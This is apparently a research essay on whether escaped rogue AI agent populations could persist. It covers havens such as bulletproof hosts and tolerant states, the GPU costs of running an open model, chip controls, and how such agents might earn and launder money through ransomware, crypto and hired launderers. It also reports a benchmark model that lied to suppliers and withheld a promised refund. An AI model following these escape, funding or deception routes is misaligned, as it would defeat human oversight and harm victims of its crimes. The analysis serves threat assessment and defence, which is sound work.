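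Customers can't count on a bulletproof host's loyalty either. Stark reportedly cooperated with Western police during Operation Endgame. An outlawed organisation that rents from such a company depends on the company's owner, who in turn depends on the government of the country where he lives.

### What a haven would do for a rogue AI population

Even a small haven could keep a much-hunted population going. Let *b* and *d* again be the rates at which an average copy starts new ones and stops. Suppose that outside the haven pursuers are winning, so that *d* is larger than *b* and the copies there would die out if left to themselves. Now let the haven send out *s* new copies a week. The number outside settles at

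*n = s / (d − b)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the haven sends out five copies a week, and that each copy outside starts 0.1 new copies a week and faces a weekly loss rate of 0.3. The population outside settles at 25. If the pursuers raise the loss rate to 0.5, the population falls to between 12 and 13, but they can't bring it to zero for good while new copies keep arriving. To do that, they have to close the haven or, as Staniland recommends, its border. For software, closing the border would mean that other networks refuse traffic from the haven. Aeza's move to new countries suggests that some copies might still get out, but even a partial block would reduce *s*, the number sent out each week, and the population outside would shrink in proportion.

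The haven might be machines that nobody inspects, such as neglected servers or hacked computers whose owners haven't noticed. These resemble Fearon and Laitin's mountains, but they have the same weakness as a collapsed state, because nobody has a reason to protect the intruder. An owner who finds a rogue agent will usually want to remove it, and may notice it sooner than ordinary malware because a large model keeps expensive processors busy and raises the electricity bill. The number of processors needed depends on the model.

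A host that profits from the arrangement would be more dependable. A hosting company wants the rent and need not know that its customer is an AI. For a service-dependent agent, the haven could be a company that runs an openly available model and doesn't ask who is paying. No state would have to approve of rogue AI, but the company's government would have to tolerate its business.

### Would a state shelter one?

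A state that lags behind in AI would have a reason to shelter a model that escaped from a leading company, because it would gain technology that the company refuses to sell it. It might also want what Russia gets from its hackers: income, intelligence, and damage to rivals that it can deny causing. It could later trade the model away, as Russia has traded prisoners.

To tolerate a rogue AI, a state only has to leave it alone. Suppose the United States told a rival that rogue agents were running in one of the rival's data centres. The rival might doubt the evidence, or suspect a pretext for spying on its computers. As long as the damage fell on foreigners, the rival could open an investigation and let it drag on. Russia has put up with years of sanctions and public accusations without giving up its most useful hackers, so pressure from other countries may not be enough to change such a policy.

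States also have strong reasons to fear sheltering a rogue AI. Russia's bargain with hackers depends on the FSB being able to reach them, their homes and their relatives. A state could switch off the copies of an AI on its own territory but not those elsewhere, which might attack its banks whatever the local copies had promised. Pakistan could at least arrest Baradar when it disliked what the Taliban were doing, and it still ended up fighting them. Sheltering a population of AIs that other governments considered a danger to everyone could also bring retaliation, perhaps against the data centres.

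A state could also get much of the benefit without sheltering a rogue AI. Russia has to keep its hackers free and reasonably content because it can't copy their skills. But whoever controls the computer on which a self-hosted agent runs can usually copy its weights. The state could then shut the agent down and run the same model under its own supervision. It would have a valuable AI, and rogue AIs would have one fewer place to hide. The model might escape again, particularly if it still had the aims that made it leave the first time. But a rogue AI would have much less to bargain with than a hacker, since its host could copy the most valuable thing it had, its weights.

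The states most likely to shelter a rogue AI may also be the least useful to it. A state under heavy sanctions has little to lose by antagonizing other countries, but it probably has few advanced chips and needs them for its own projects. The countries with the most computing power have more to lose, including stock markets, hospitals and AI companies. Russia is somewhere between the two.

A state therefore seems unlikely to deliberately sponsor agents it can't control. It seems much more likely to tolerate them through neglect, particularly while they are few and do no harm at home. Those who expect suppression can reasonably answer that the state would stop tolerating the agents if they became dangerous, as Russia apparently did with Aeza over the drug market. That would limit how large a population could safely grow in the haven, but the host would still have little reason to hunt down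 a small one that pays its rent.

### Which parts of a haven software needs

An AI needs less from a haven than a guerrilla army does, but it still needs computers to run on. The table compares the two.

| What a haven provides | Self-hosted agent | Service-dependent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from arrest | Needs machines that police can't seize | Needs a model supplier that won't cut it off |
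| Time to reorganise | Needs time to earn money and replace lost machines, but not to train new members | Needs time to find another supplier |
| Storage | Can store weights almost anywhere, though it also needs somewhere to keep money | Has only a few text files to store, plus money |
| Recruitment | Can copy itself if it has enough computing power | Can copy itself if it can buy more model access |
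| Contact with suppliers | Needs processors, electricity and a network connection | Needs model access and a network connection |

The need for storage and recruits tied the Taliban to Pakistan's towns and refugee camps, but it would hardly matter for a rogue AI. Dependence on a host would matter more for an AI than it does for people. A hacker who falls out with the FSB might still cross a border with everything he knows, but if a host cuts an AI agent's power, the agent stops at once and only copies elsewhere can carry on. The AI would be safest with several hosts who don't know about one another, though it would have to find and pay each of them.

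A rogue AI may also need human helpers. If it can't rent a building, sign for a delivery of chips or repair a machine itself, someone has to do so for it, and police can arrest that person. The AI would then need a haven for its helpers as well as its machines.

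## What computing hardware would a rogue AI population need to hold?

A rogue AI needs hosts and helpers mainly because it needs processors. An agent runs on processors and has to keep paying for them, much as guerrillas rely on villages for shelter and food. Unlike guerrillas without food, a model can survive without processors if its weights are stored, and someone could restart it ten years later.

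Even AI companies run short of processors. The Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled a model called Kimi K3 in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity (Krywko 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Moonshot had the model's weights and the engineers to run it, but not enough hardware to run as many copies as its customers needed.

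### One running copy of a large open model

Kimi K3 is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights and several companies have published measurements of it. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls its successor, K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training, and the GPU rental company Spheron lists the same file size for both, so the hardware figures for K3 should be about right for K3.1 Pro.

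K3's weights consist of 2.78 trillion numbers, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Moonshot stores most of them in half a byte each, and the whole file is 1.56 terabytes (AMD, 2026).

All of that has to fit in the GPUs' own memory. K3 consists largely of 896 blocks called experts, and it uses only 16 of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). But the next token may need a different 16, so all 896 have to stay loaded. K3 therefore needs fairly little calculation but a lot of memory, and the memory requirement determines the smallest machine that can run it.

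AMD's example uses eight of its MI355X GPUs, each with 288 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). On each GPU, the weights take up 191 gibibytes and a conversation of a million tokens takes another 14, which leaves 83 for other conversations and the software. Eight of NVIDIA's B300s are also enough, although vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of a widely used program for running models, says that K3 "can barely fit". Older chips have less memory, so more are needed. The same guide gives a minimum of 16 for NVIDIA's B200, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* guide uses 32 of the even older H200. Moonshot recommends 64 or more GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, but that advice is for a business with many customers, and an agent that only needed to keep itself running could use eight MI355Xs or B300s.

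Eight GPUs could run many AI agents at once. *Running Kimi K3 on B300*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports tests from August 2026 in which each GPU handled 6,083 tokens a second while every user received 50 a second. At that rate, an eight-GPU machine would handle almost 49,000 tokens a second, including both what the model reads and what it writes. Agents read far more than they write. If we assume for illustration that one token in fifty is written, the machine could keep about 20 agents writing continuously at 50 tokens a second each.

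A machine with eight B300 GPUs draws about 14 kilowatts day and night, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. That comes to about 10,000 kilowatt-hours a month, or about $1,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting the chips costs much more. SemiAnalysis gives separate prices for the largest cloud companies, newer companies that specialise in GPUs, and retail customers. The table shows what each price comes to for eight GPUs over a 730-hour month.

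| Price level | Per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs, per hour | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud companies | $2.26 | $18.08 | $13,200 | $158,000 |
| Specialist GPU companies | $2.52 | $20.16 | $14,700 | $177,000 |
| Retail | $3.00 | $24.00 | $17,500 | $210,000 |

A customer who wants a single machine, and would rather not sign a long contract, will probably pay the retail price or more.

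### What a copy would have to earn

To pay for itself at these prices, one running copy of K3 would have to earn $18 to $24 an hour, around the clock, after its other expenses. Segerie and Gédéon's figure of a dollar an hour is too low for a model that needs eight GPUs, but it is about what each agent would have to earn if 20 agents shared the machine.

All 20 need paying work all the time, because the rent is the same when the machine is idle. To grow, the population needs still more work. At the retail rent of $24 an hour, a copy that earns $24 an hour can keep its machine indefinitely but can't afford a second. If it earns $48 an hour, it can rent two machines, but the agents on the second must then find their own customers or victims. The next section discusses where the money might come from.

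Buying the machine would avoid monthly rent but require much more money at the start. A new server with eight B300s costs roughly $450,000, which is more than two years' retail rent, and the police might seize it in the first month. If copies lasted only about seven months on average, as in the earlier calculation based on ransomware brands, renting would usually be the better choice, though the landlord could switch the machine off.

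### Bigger models and smaller ones

Wijk's estimate in the 2024 thread was for a much larger system, a hypothetical model with about 10 terabytes of weights at one byte per parameter, spread over twenty machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Each machine would hold some of the model's layers and pass its partial results to the next, so the links between machines could become the bottleneck. Wijk assumed that each link carries one gigabyte a second and that each token produces about 32 kilobytes of partial results. That allows at most about 30,000 tokens a second, which Wijk halved to be realistic. At that rate, the GPUs would be using 20–25% of their computing capacity. Wijk thought this was borderline but would probably work.

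The largest open model of 2026 runs on one machine, so the estimate of twenty was far too high for it. Twenty may still be about right for a model that escapes from a leading company, since those companies mostly don't publish the size of their best models.

The same calculation shows that a large model would run poorly on scattered home computers. A slow home connection uploads about 10 megabits a second, 1/800 the speed of Wijk's link. The limit of 30,000 tokens a second would fall to about 38, shared among all the agents using the model, and delays between houses would reduce it further. K3 would also need at least 65 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights.

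Small models are the better argument that hardware will be easy to find. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows new models closely, was astonished in August by Qwen 3.8, an open model with 27 billion parameters that came within one point of open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion on a widely used index of ability. It takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one data-centre GPU, or about 14 gigabytes at half a byte, which fits on one gaming card. Running one copy on a B300, a chip with far more capacity than it needs, would cost about $2,200 a month at retail prices.

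A model that scores well on an index may still be unable to spend months running a business, dealing with a suspicious landlord and recovering from its own mistakes. A rogue population would need data-centre machines if survival takes the abilities of the very best models. But if a model the size of Qwen 3.8 is enough, the population could run on hardware that millions of people already have at home, and no plausible system of chip controls would cover all of that hardware.

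### Is compute the easiest thing to control?

Ngo expected payments for compute to be relatively easy to stop, and added that agents spending millions of dollars on it would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which the authorities could detect in many ways. Wijk pointed to the many untracked GPUs and to the low power use of a single installation, which would make it hard to find. Another participant said that governments would have to stop people from buying or renting ordinary eight-GPU machines, the same machines that thousands of legitimate companies buy or rent.

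The figures above support both of them, but for populations of different sizes. One copy of K3 costs about as much to run as a small start-up might spend on computing, and draws as much power as a dozen American homes. A population of 200 copies, the size reached in the first section's invented example, would spend between $2.6 million and $3.5 million a month and need either many suppliers or a few very large accounts. Each extra copy adds labour, but it also adds a machine to pay for and another person who might become suspicious of the customer.

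Most of the world's AI chips are also in places someone could search. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing clusters. About 75% of the computing power in the dataset was in the United States, and companies owned about 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019. The largest cluster, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 chips. The owners of such clusters know roughly what each machine is for and can inspect it. But the dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, and big clusters are the easiest to count.

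A small share of the remainder would be enough for a small population. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that all the AI chips sold so far were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. At 32 older GPUs per copy, 200 copies of K3 would need 6,400 GPUs, or about 0.04% of that total. Even if a government controlled 99% of the chips, the other 1% could hold more than 4,000 copies. The concentration of chips is therefore good evidence that rogue AIs could not match the leading companies, though Wijk never claimed they could, and only weak evidence that rogue AIs could not exist.

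Chip smuggling shows how well governments currently keep track of AI hardware. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas businessman and his company over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. At around $30,000 a chip, that case involved about 5,000 chips, enough for more than 150 copies of K3.

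This is decent evidence that a determined buyer can get chips past an export control, but it tells us less about whether the buyer can keep them running unnoticed. The smugglers were people with companies and bank accounts, and their customers were mostly in a country whose government wanted the chips to arrive. The chips could go into an ordinary data centre there, with a signed lease and a power contract. A rogue AI hunted everywhere would also have to hide its chips from the local authorities for as long as they ran, unless it had found one of the havens described in the previous section.

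Identity checks at cloud companies are the other obvious control. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained very powerful models. The rule had not taken effect by the end of 2025. Even in force, it would have been poorly suited to finding rogue AIs. Training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs, but running a copy takes only eight and would not have been reported. An identity check also wouldn't show whether the customer or an AI was controlling the machine. It would stop an AI that had no person or company to open an account for it, which may be the most common case, at least at first.

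Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to go much further. They compare AI chips to uranium and propose that states should reliably know where every high-end chip is, through records of shipments and inventories, features in the chips that report their location, and proof that owners have scrapped obsolete ones. They have terrorists and small pariah states in mind, but the same records would help in a search for rogue AIs. The comparison with uranium makes the plan look somewhat easier than it is. Few people have a lawful use for enriched uranium, whereas AI chips are for sale to almost any business, and millions are already in use without location-reporting features.

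Unlike a manhunt, controls of this kind could wipe out the population without the pursuers having to find every last copy. Suppose the controls make new machines so hard to get that each copy in the first section's example starts only 0.05 new copies a week instead of 0.10. The population then settles at 75 instead of 200. If the rate falls below 0.02, the fixed part of the weekly loss rate, even a small population dies out, because copies lose machines to unpaid bills, broken parts and bad luck faster than they can replace them. The pursuers would have to keep the controls tight for years, though, and the stored weights would still be there when the controls were relaxed.

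Wijk expected the pursuers' position to improve over time, as companies and governments handled newer GPUs with more care. Models like Qwen 3.8 have the opposite effect, because they make old, untracked chips more useful. So far the second trend looks faster, since tracking every chip is still mostly a proposal and anyone can already download Qwen.

### Agents that use someone else's hardware

A service-dependent agent avoids almost all of these requirements. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay about agents built with the open-source program OpenClaw, puts the files that distinguish one such agent from another at about 50 kilobytes. K3's weights are about 30 million times larger. Over a slow home connection, the agent's files would upload in a small fraction of a second, while the weights would take two weeks. The agent still needs a computer, but a very cheap one is enough because the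 model runs on its provider's GPUs.

An agent that buys access to a hosted model pays by the token. Moonshot charges $2 for every million tokens that K3.1 Pro reads and $10 for every million it writes, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). An agent that read ten million tokens a day and wrote one million would pay $30 a day, or about $900 a month, ignoring any discount for text it sends repeatedly. Renting a whole machine costs between $434 and $576 a day, so self-hosting becomes cheaper only when about 15 to 20 such agents share the machine. A new population with little money would therefore have good reason to start by buying access.

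But the company that supplies the model can stop serving rogue agents. It sees everything an agent reads and writes, because all of it passes through the company's computers. No guerrilla army has had to send its plans through its enemy so constantly. Someone who rents out a bare machine, by contrast, may see little beyond the bill and the power use. The model company can also close an account immediately, without a warrant or a foreign government's help, and one well-chosen rule could close hundreds of accounts together.

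The company has to recognise the agent first, and it won't be able to do that from the amount of use. People's Daily Online reports that users of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, sent 119 trillion tokens through Chinese models in one week of November 2026. A thousand agents of the kind just described would use 77 billion a week, less than a thousandth of that. They would also look much like the many OpenClaw agents that have responsible owners. *Personality Self-Replicators* recommends that suppliers and hosting companies plan now how to tell the two apart, but says that doing so may become very hard.

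An agent that loses one supplier can also look for another, which is why the essay rates a cut-off as only partly effective. How much the agent loses depends on the model it was using. If the model is closed, the company that made it can refuse to sell access anywhere, and the agent has to switch to another model, probably a weaker one. A refusal matters much less if the model is open. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in November for others to run independently. Even if Moonshot turned away every suspicious customer from its own service, the agent could still get the same model from any other company that had downloaded it and checked its customers less strictly.

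## How do outlawed organisations earn and launder money, and could an AI do it?

A rogue AI population needs a regular income to rent compute, even from suppliers that never ask who their customers are. A machine for one copy of K3 rents for roughly $13,000 to $17,500 a month, and the payment must be in a form the supplier will accept. Outlawed organisations earn far more than this and lose very little of it to the police. But some earn it by controlling roads or selling cocaine, which software can't easily do, and most depend on other people to launder it.

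### What the groups earn

Ransomware groups probably take in a little under a billion dollars a year. According to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*, the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments for 2025 and expects the figure to reach $900 million as it identifies more. It raised its 2024 figure in the same way, from $813 million to $892 million, so payments may not have fallen in 2025.

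American banks and other financial companies report suspicious payments to FinCEN, a US Treasury bureau. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) puts ransomware payments at $1.1 billion for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. These totals leave out any payment that no American company reported, and they include some attempted payments. Chainalysis can count only the payments it has linked to criminals.

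Estimates of the share of victims who pay vary much more, mainly because they cover different victims. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that Chainalysis puts the share at 28% for 2025, down from 79% in 2022 and nearly two-thirds in 2024. Part of the latest drop may be due to the criminals exaggerating, as they claimed 50% more attacks. Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to extortion, reported a rate of 23% for the third quarter of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a new low in the second quarter of 2026, with only 15% of victims paying when attackers had stolen data without encrypting it. But the security company Sophos (2026) found that 48% of victims paid when attackers had encrypted their files.

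One reason for refusing to pay is that criminals break their promises. When police took down LockBit in February 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. After a theft from the software company Klue in June 2026, someone reportedly paid the attackers to destroy what they had taken, but a second criminal group also had samples. A rogue AI would have at least as much trouble convincing a victim that no copy of the files remained. It might not need a famous name, though, since "lone wolf" attackers made up the largest share of Coveware's cases, 17%, in the second quarter of 2026.

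The victims who do pay could support a small AI population. Coveware's median payment that quarter was $150,000, enough to rent a K3 machine for more than eight months. FinCEN connected the group Akira with about $121 million over three years, or about $40 million a year, which would roughly cover the retail rent for 200 copies. The ransom payments that Chainalysis traced in 2025 would be enough to rent about 3,900 machines for a year, with about 31,000 GPUs in total. Even a rogue population that took over the entire ransomware business would therefore have less than a sixth as many chips as the xAI cluster described in the previous section.

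Drug cartels earn much more, though nobody knows how much. A 2010 US government study estimated that between $19 billion and $29 billion in criminal proceeds flowed from the United States to Mexico each year. In the same year, RAND researchers used US drug consumption and wholesale prices to estimate Mexican groups' revenue from drug exports to the United States at only about $6.6 billion. Both figures predate the fentanyl trade. The US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* gives no separate total for cartels, but states that fraud and drug trafficking generate hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

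Insurgents often live on taxes. UN monitors reported in 2021 that estimates of the Taliban's yearly revenue ranged from $300 million to more than $1.6 billion. Some of it came from drugs, but the researcher David Mansfield found that in Nimroz, a smuggling province on the Iranian border, the Taliban collected much more from fuel and other legal goods. Al-Shabaab in Somalia taxes imports, farms and businesses, including businesses in government-held areas. The Hiraal Institute, a Somali research group, estimated the group's income in 2020 at $15 million or more a month. Estimates of what Colombia's FARC earned from cocaine ranged from $200 million to $3.5 billion a year.

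Taxes of this kind depend on gunmen who can stop a lorry or visit a shopkeeper who hasn't paid. An AI has no obvious way to collect them without recruiting a militia, and it couldn't grow coca or carry cocaine either. It could most easily copy ransomware and online fraud, because the criminals behind them already work through computers.

### Why groups hire launderers

UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, divides laundering into three stages. Placement moves the money away from the crime and into the financial system. Layering disguises the trail, and integration returns the money to the criminal from what looks like a legitimate source. This model fits cash best. Ransomware groups are paid electronically, and Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the ransomware payments reported to FinCEN. These groups have no banknotes to deposit, but Bitcoin's public ledger records every transfer, so their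 difficulties are disguising the trail and converting the proceeds into ordinary money.

Many criminals pay professionals to launder their money. The U.S. Treasury describes networks of brokers who usually take no part in the original crime and have the contacts to move money for many clients. They also recruit "money mules", people who receive or carry the money and may not know where it came from. In two of the Treasury's fraud and extortion cases, the launderers kept about 20% of the money.

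Mexican cartels can pay less to launder their money by using Chinese networks. FinCEN (2025) explains that Mexico has limited deposits of cash dollars since 2010, which makes it hard for cartels to bank their American earnings at home. China lets its citizens change only about $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and many want more. The Chinese networks buy the cartels' dollars and sell them to these customers, while partners in Mexico pay the cartels in pesos almost immediately. The networks can charge the cartels less than other launderers because they make most of their money from the Chinese buyers. They also take on much of the risk of losing the cash.

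FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* identifies 137,153 reports from 2020 to 2024 that may involve these networks, covering about $312 billion. This total isn't an estimate of the money they laundered, because a report can include lawful payments, failed transfers and money moving between two accounts, and later reports may repeat earlier ones. The median report covered about $86,000 and the average $2.3 million, so a few very large reports make up much of the total. Even if only a tenth were criminal money, that would be about $6 billion a year, several times what all ransomware groups earn. The sums a small rogue AI population needed would be too small to stand out in a market of this size.

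Authorities recover very little criminal money. UNODC (2011) estimated that they seize and freeze less than 1% of illicit financial flows, a figure people still quote. Compliance Week's *FATF focus on criminal asset recovery points to a more investigatory role* attributes an estimate of 1–2% to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against laundering. FATF (2025) itself says only that the share appears to be very low, and that more than 80% of jurisdictions recover criminal assets with low or moderate effectiveness. These percentages are rough because nobody can measure the total. UNODC estimated criminal proceeds at $2.1 trillion (UN News, 2011), but if the real figure were half that, the share recovered would still be below 2%.

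Authorities confiscate little criminal money on average. Most criminals lose nothing to them in a given year, but a few lose nearly everything. In October 2025 American prosecutors moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoins, then worth $15 billion, from the Cambodian businessman Chen Zhi, whom they accused of running scam compounds staffed by forced labour. A rogue AI whose copies all drew on one wallet could also lose nearly everything.

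### Garantex and the way back to ordinary money

Someone eventually has to exchange a cryptocurrency ransom for money that can pay ordinary bills. The Record (2025) notes that most ransomware gangs in FinCEN's data used unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges to launder money. The best known of these exchanges was Garantex, founded in 2019 and run mainly from Moscow. The United States sanctioned it in April 2022, after tracing more than $100 million from criminals and darknet markets to it. American companies could no longer deal with it, but its Russian customers could, and it kept operating for nearly three years. The US Justice Department says it processed at least $96 billion in total, much of it presumably for people who had committed no crime.

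In March 2025 American, German and Finnish police seized Garantex's websites and servers and froze over $26 million. Tether, which issues the most widely used dollar-linked cryptocurrency, separately blocked wallets holding about $28 million, and Garantex suspended its services. Indian police arrested one of Garantex's administrators, Aleksej Besciokov, who was on holiday in Kerala.

Garantex's business soon moved to a new exchange called Grinex. The US Treasury says that Garantex staff created Grinex, and that customers recovered their frozen balances through a new cryptocurrency tied to the rouble. Grinex had handled billions of dollars by the time the United States sanctioned it in August 2025. For a customer in Moscow, the closure of Garantex interrupted service for some weeks. But the investigators had also obtained copies of Garantex's customer and accounting databases, which they will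 be able to use for years.

An exchange like Garantex could survive sanctions because Russia let it operate and local people wanted what it sold. Elsewhere, launderers most often get stuck when moving money from cryptocurrency into a bank account. A regulated exchange must identify its customers and can check incoming coins against lists of stolen ones. Ilya Lichtenstein, a skilled hacker, stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and his wife helped him launder them. More than five years later, about 94,000 were still in the original wallet. The couple may have been waiting partly because the price was rising, but they had also had accounts frozen when they couldn't explain the money. Investigators found the keys to the wallet in a file he had stored online.

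### What an AI would need to buy

An AI might avoid part of this problem. Lichtenstein needed dollars to live on, but a rogue AI would need compute, and some companies sell that for cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues consider such sellers essential to a self-sovereign agent. An agent has no legal identity with which to open a bank account, but a cryptocurrency wallet belongs to whoever holds its keys, and no bank has to approve the owner. The table shows how much an agent could do with cryptocurrency.

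| Purchase | Would cryptocurrency do? | Who might refuse or report the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | With some suppliers | The company running the model |
| GPUs from a large cloud company | Usually not, since it wants a card or bank account and a named customer | The cloud company and the bank |
| GPUs from a smaller company | Sometimes | The company, or the exchange where it sells the coins |
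| Its own servers, in rented space | Rarely, since this takes contracts, deliveries and a power supply | The seller, the landlord and the bank |
| Human helpers | Often | The helper |

An AI that pays in cryptocurrency passes the problem of conversion to the seller, who has to pay wages and electricity bills in ordinary money. If the coins were stolen, an exchange may freeze them when the seller tries to cash them in. A hosting company that has lost money this way will probably check its next customer more carefully. Honestly earned coins wouldn't cause this problem unless someone had connected the wallet with a rogue AI.

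A rogue AI could also try to pass the identity checks. *Weaponizing Artificial Intelligence* (Velasco, Flores Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) lists false identities and attempts to get round customer checks among the ways criminals already use AI. But the company can still close an account months after it was opened if the payments look wrong or the supposed owner can't be reached in person. The AI would then lose the machine and any money it had paid in advance. A human accomplice with a real company would be more dependable, for reasons given in the next section.

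Ngo guesses that payments for compute would be easier to stop than crimes. This seems right for big purchases, because a dozen large cloud companies can refuse a suspicious customer, while nobody can protect every potential victim of fraud. It is less convincing for a single machine, or for model access at $900 a month, as long as some companies accept cryptocurrency and do little to check their customers.

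### Can AI agents earn the money?

Developers have tested AI agents at paid work, shopkeeping, trading and theft. Most of the published results come from models that were about a year old by late 2026, so they are better evidence of which kinds of earning are hard than of how much the best current models could earn.

SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in February 2025, contains more than 1,400 real freelance software jobs worth $1 million in total. Models were credited with a job's fee if their work passed the tests, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned about $400,000. Agents did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, released that October, in which human evaluators judged whether a client would accept their work on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, a figure cited by Qu and colleagues,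 and earned $1,720 of a possible $144,000. Models could therefore do many software jobs with clear tests in early 2025, but agents could still rarely complete whole projects to a client's standard that October.

Neither test required the agent to find a client, agree a price or collect payment. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for months. It starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the first version, from February 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, while one human player finished with $844. But Claude's results varied widely, and every model had runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 over a simulated year in a harder version. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance,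 and it made some of that money by lying to suppliers and promising a refund that it never sent.

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with people to restock the shelves. The shop began with about $1,000 and ended with less than $800. Employees talked the model into discounts, it sold metal cubes at a loss, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. With newer models and better tools, the shop mostly made a profit later that year, although staff could still persuade the model to consider some very bad deals. A rogue AI would be dealing with strangers, who would have more to gain by cheating it than the employees did.

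Trading requires no customers, but other traders are trying to take the agent's money. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency with no human help. After about two and a half weeks, Qwen3 Max was up 22% and DeepSeek about 5%, while the other four had lost between 31% and 63%. The period was much too short to tell skill from luck, but a population of AI copies that relied on trading like this for income would have lost most of its members.

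Agents can also make a little money without much skill. Qu and colleagues describe one that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If it could keep that up, it would make about $870 a month, which would almost pay for the moderately busy service-dependent agent in the previous section, or for about a twentieth of a K3 machine.

The most worrying test results are for theft. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic reported on agents that attacked simulated copies of smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Three models together produced attacks worth $4.6 million on contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended. The researchers then tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all, and for one of the models, GPT-5, the whole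 search cost $3,476. That is a profit of only $218, but models have since become much better at finding flaws and the cost of a search has probably fallen. Contract owners can use the same models to find the flaws first.

People have already used AI agents for extortion. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its Claude Code program to break into at least 17 organisations, choose which data to steal, and write ransom notes with demands that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic didn't say how much the victims paid. The agent did most of the technical work, but a person chose the crime and would have had to handle any ransom.

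A rogue agent may also struggle to cover its costs through lawful work, and better models would make this harder. If an agent running on K3 can do a job profitably, so can anyone else who rents K3, and competition will push the price of the job down towards the cost of the compute. A rogue agent has extra costs, including lost machines and time spent hiding, and many clients will want a contract with a real company. Crime would give it an advantage because most companies' agents refuse to commit crimes, though human criminals can run open models too. But the more a population of rogue agents relied on crime, the more victims would ask the police to find it.

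### An AI as a launderer's customer

The market for laundering would help a rogue AI in the same way it helps a ransomware affiliate who knows nothing about banking. The AI could pay a fee to people who already have a network of mules, rather than build one itself or make contacts in Moscow. Many of these launderers deal with clients by text message, and they would have little reason to care whether a client was human.

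The fee itself wouldn't stop it. Qu and colleagues say that an agent pays its way when its expected revenue at least equals its operating costs, which they list as model use, tools, cloud services, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Laundering reduces the revenue it can spend. If *R* is monthly revenue, *f* the share the launderer keeps, *q* the share of the remainder lost to theft and seizure, and *C* the monthly cost, the condition becomes

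*R × (1 − f) × (1 − q) ≥ C*

If a machine costs $17,500 a month, the fee is 20%, and we assume, without data, that 10% is lost, the copy must bring in about $24,300 a month. With a 40% fee and 30% losses, it would need about $41,700, less than a third of the median ransom reported by Coveware. Sudden losses are more dangerous than the same losses spread over time, because a copy that loses two months' money in one theft can't pay its next bill.

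Some launderers steal from their clients, who can't go to court. A cartel can respond with violence, and fear of this keeps many launderers honest. An AI would have to rely on the weaker protection of criminal forums, or divide its money among several launderers and accept that some would cheat. It could threaten to expose a thief, but this would draw attention to the AI.

The launderer may also be working for the police. An Indian man named Anurag Murarka advertised on darknet markets that he would turn cryptocurrency into cash and post it to customers in the United States. After his arrest, the FBI ran the business for almost a year to gather information about its customers. An AI that used such a service would reveal some of its payments to investigators, who might then trace its other wallets and the companies it rented machines from. Copies that shared a launderer would share the risk.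 Even if Wijk's separate cells each had their own launderer, they could still fail together if those launderers all relied on the same exchange.

### North Korea as a model

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI someone had deliberately unleashed could imitate North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. They write that a sufficiently advanced system might repeat these thefts on a larger scale and use the money to copy itself into scattered data centres and pay for bigger projects. They don't discuss how it would launder the proceeds.

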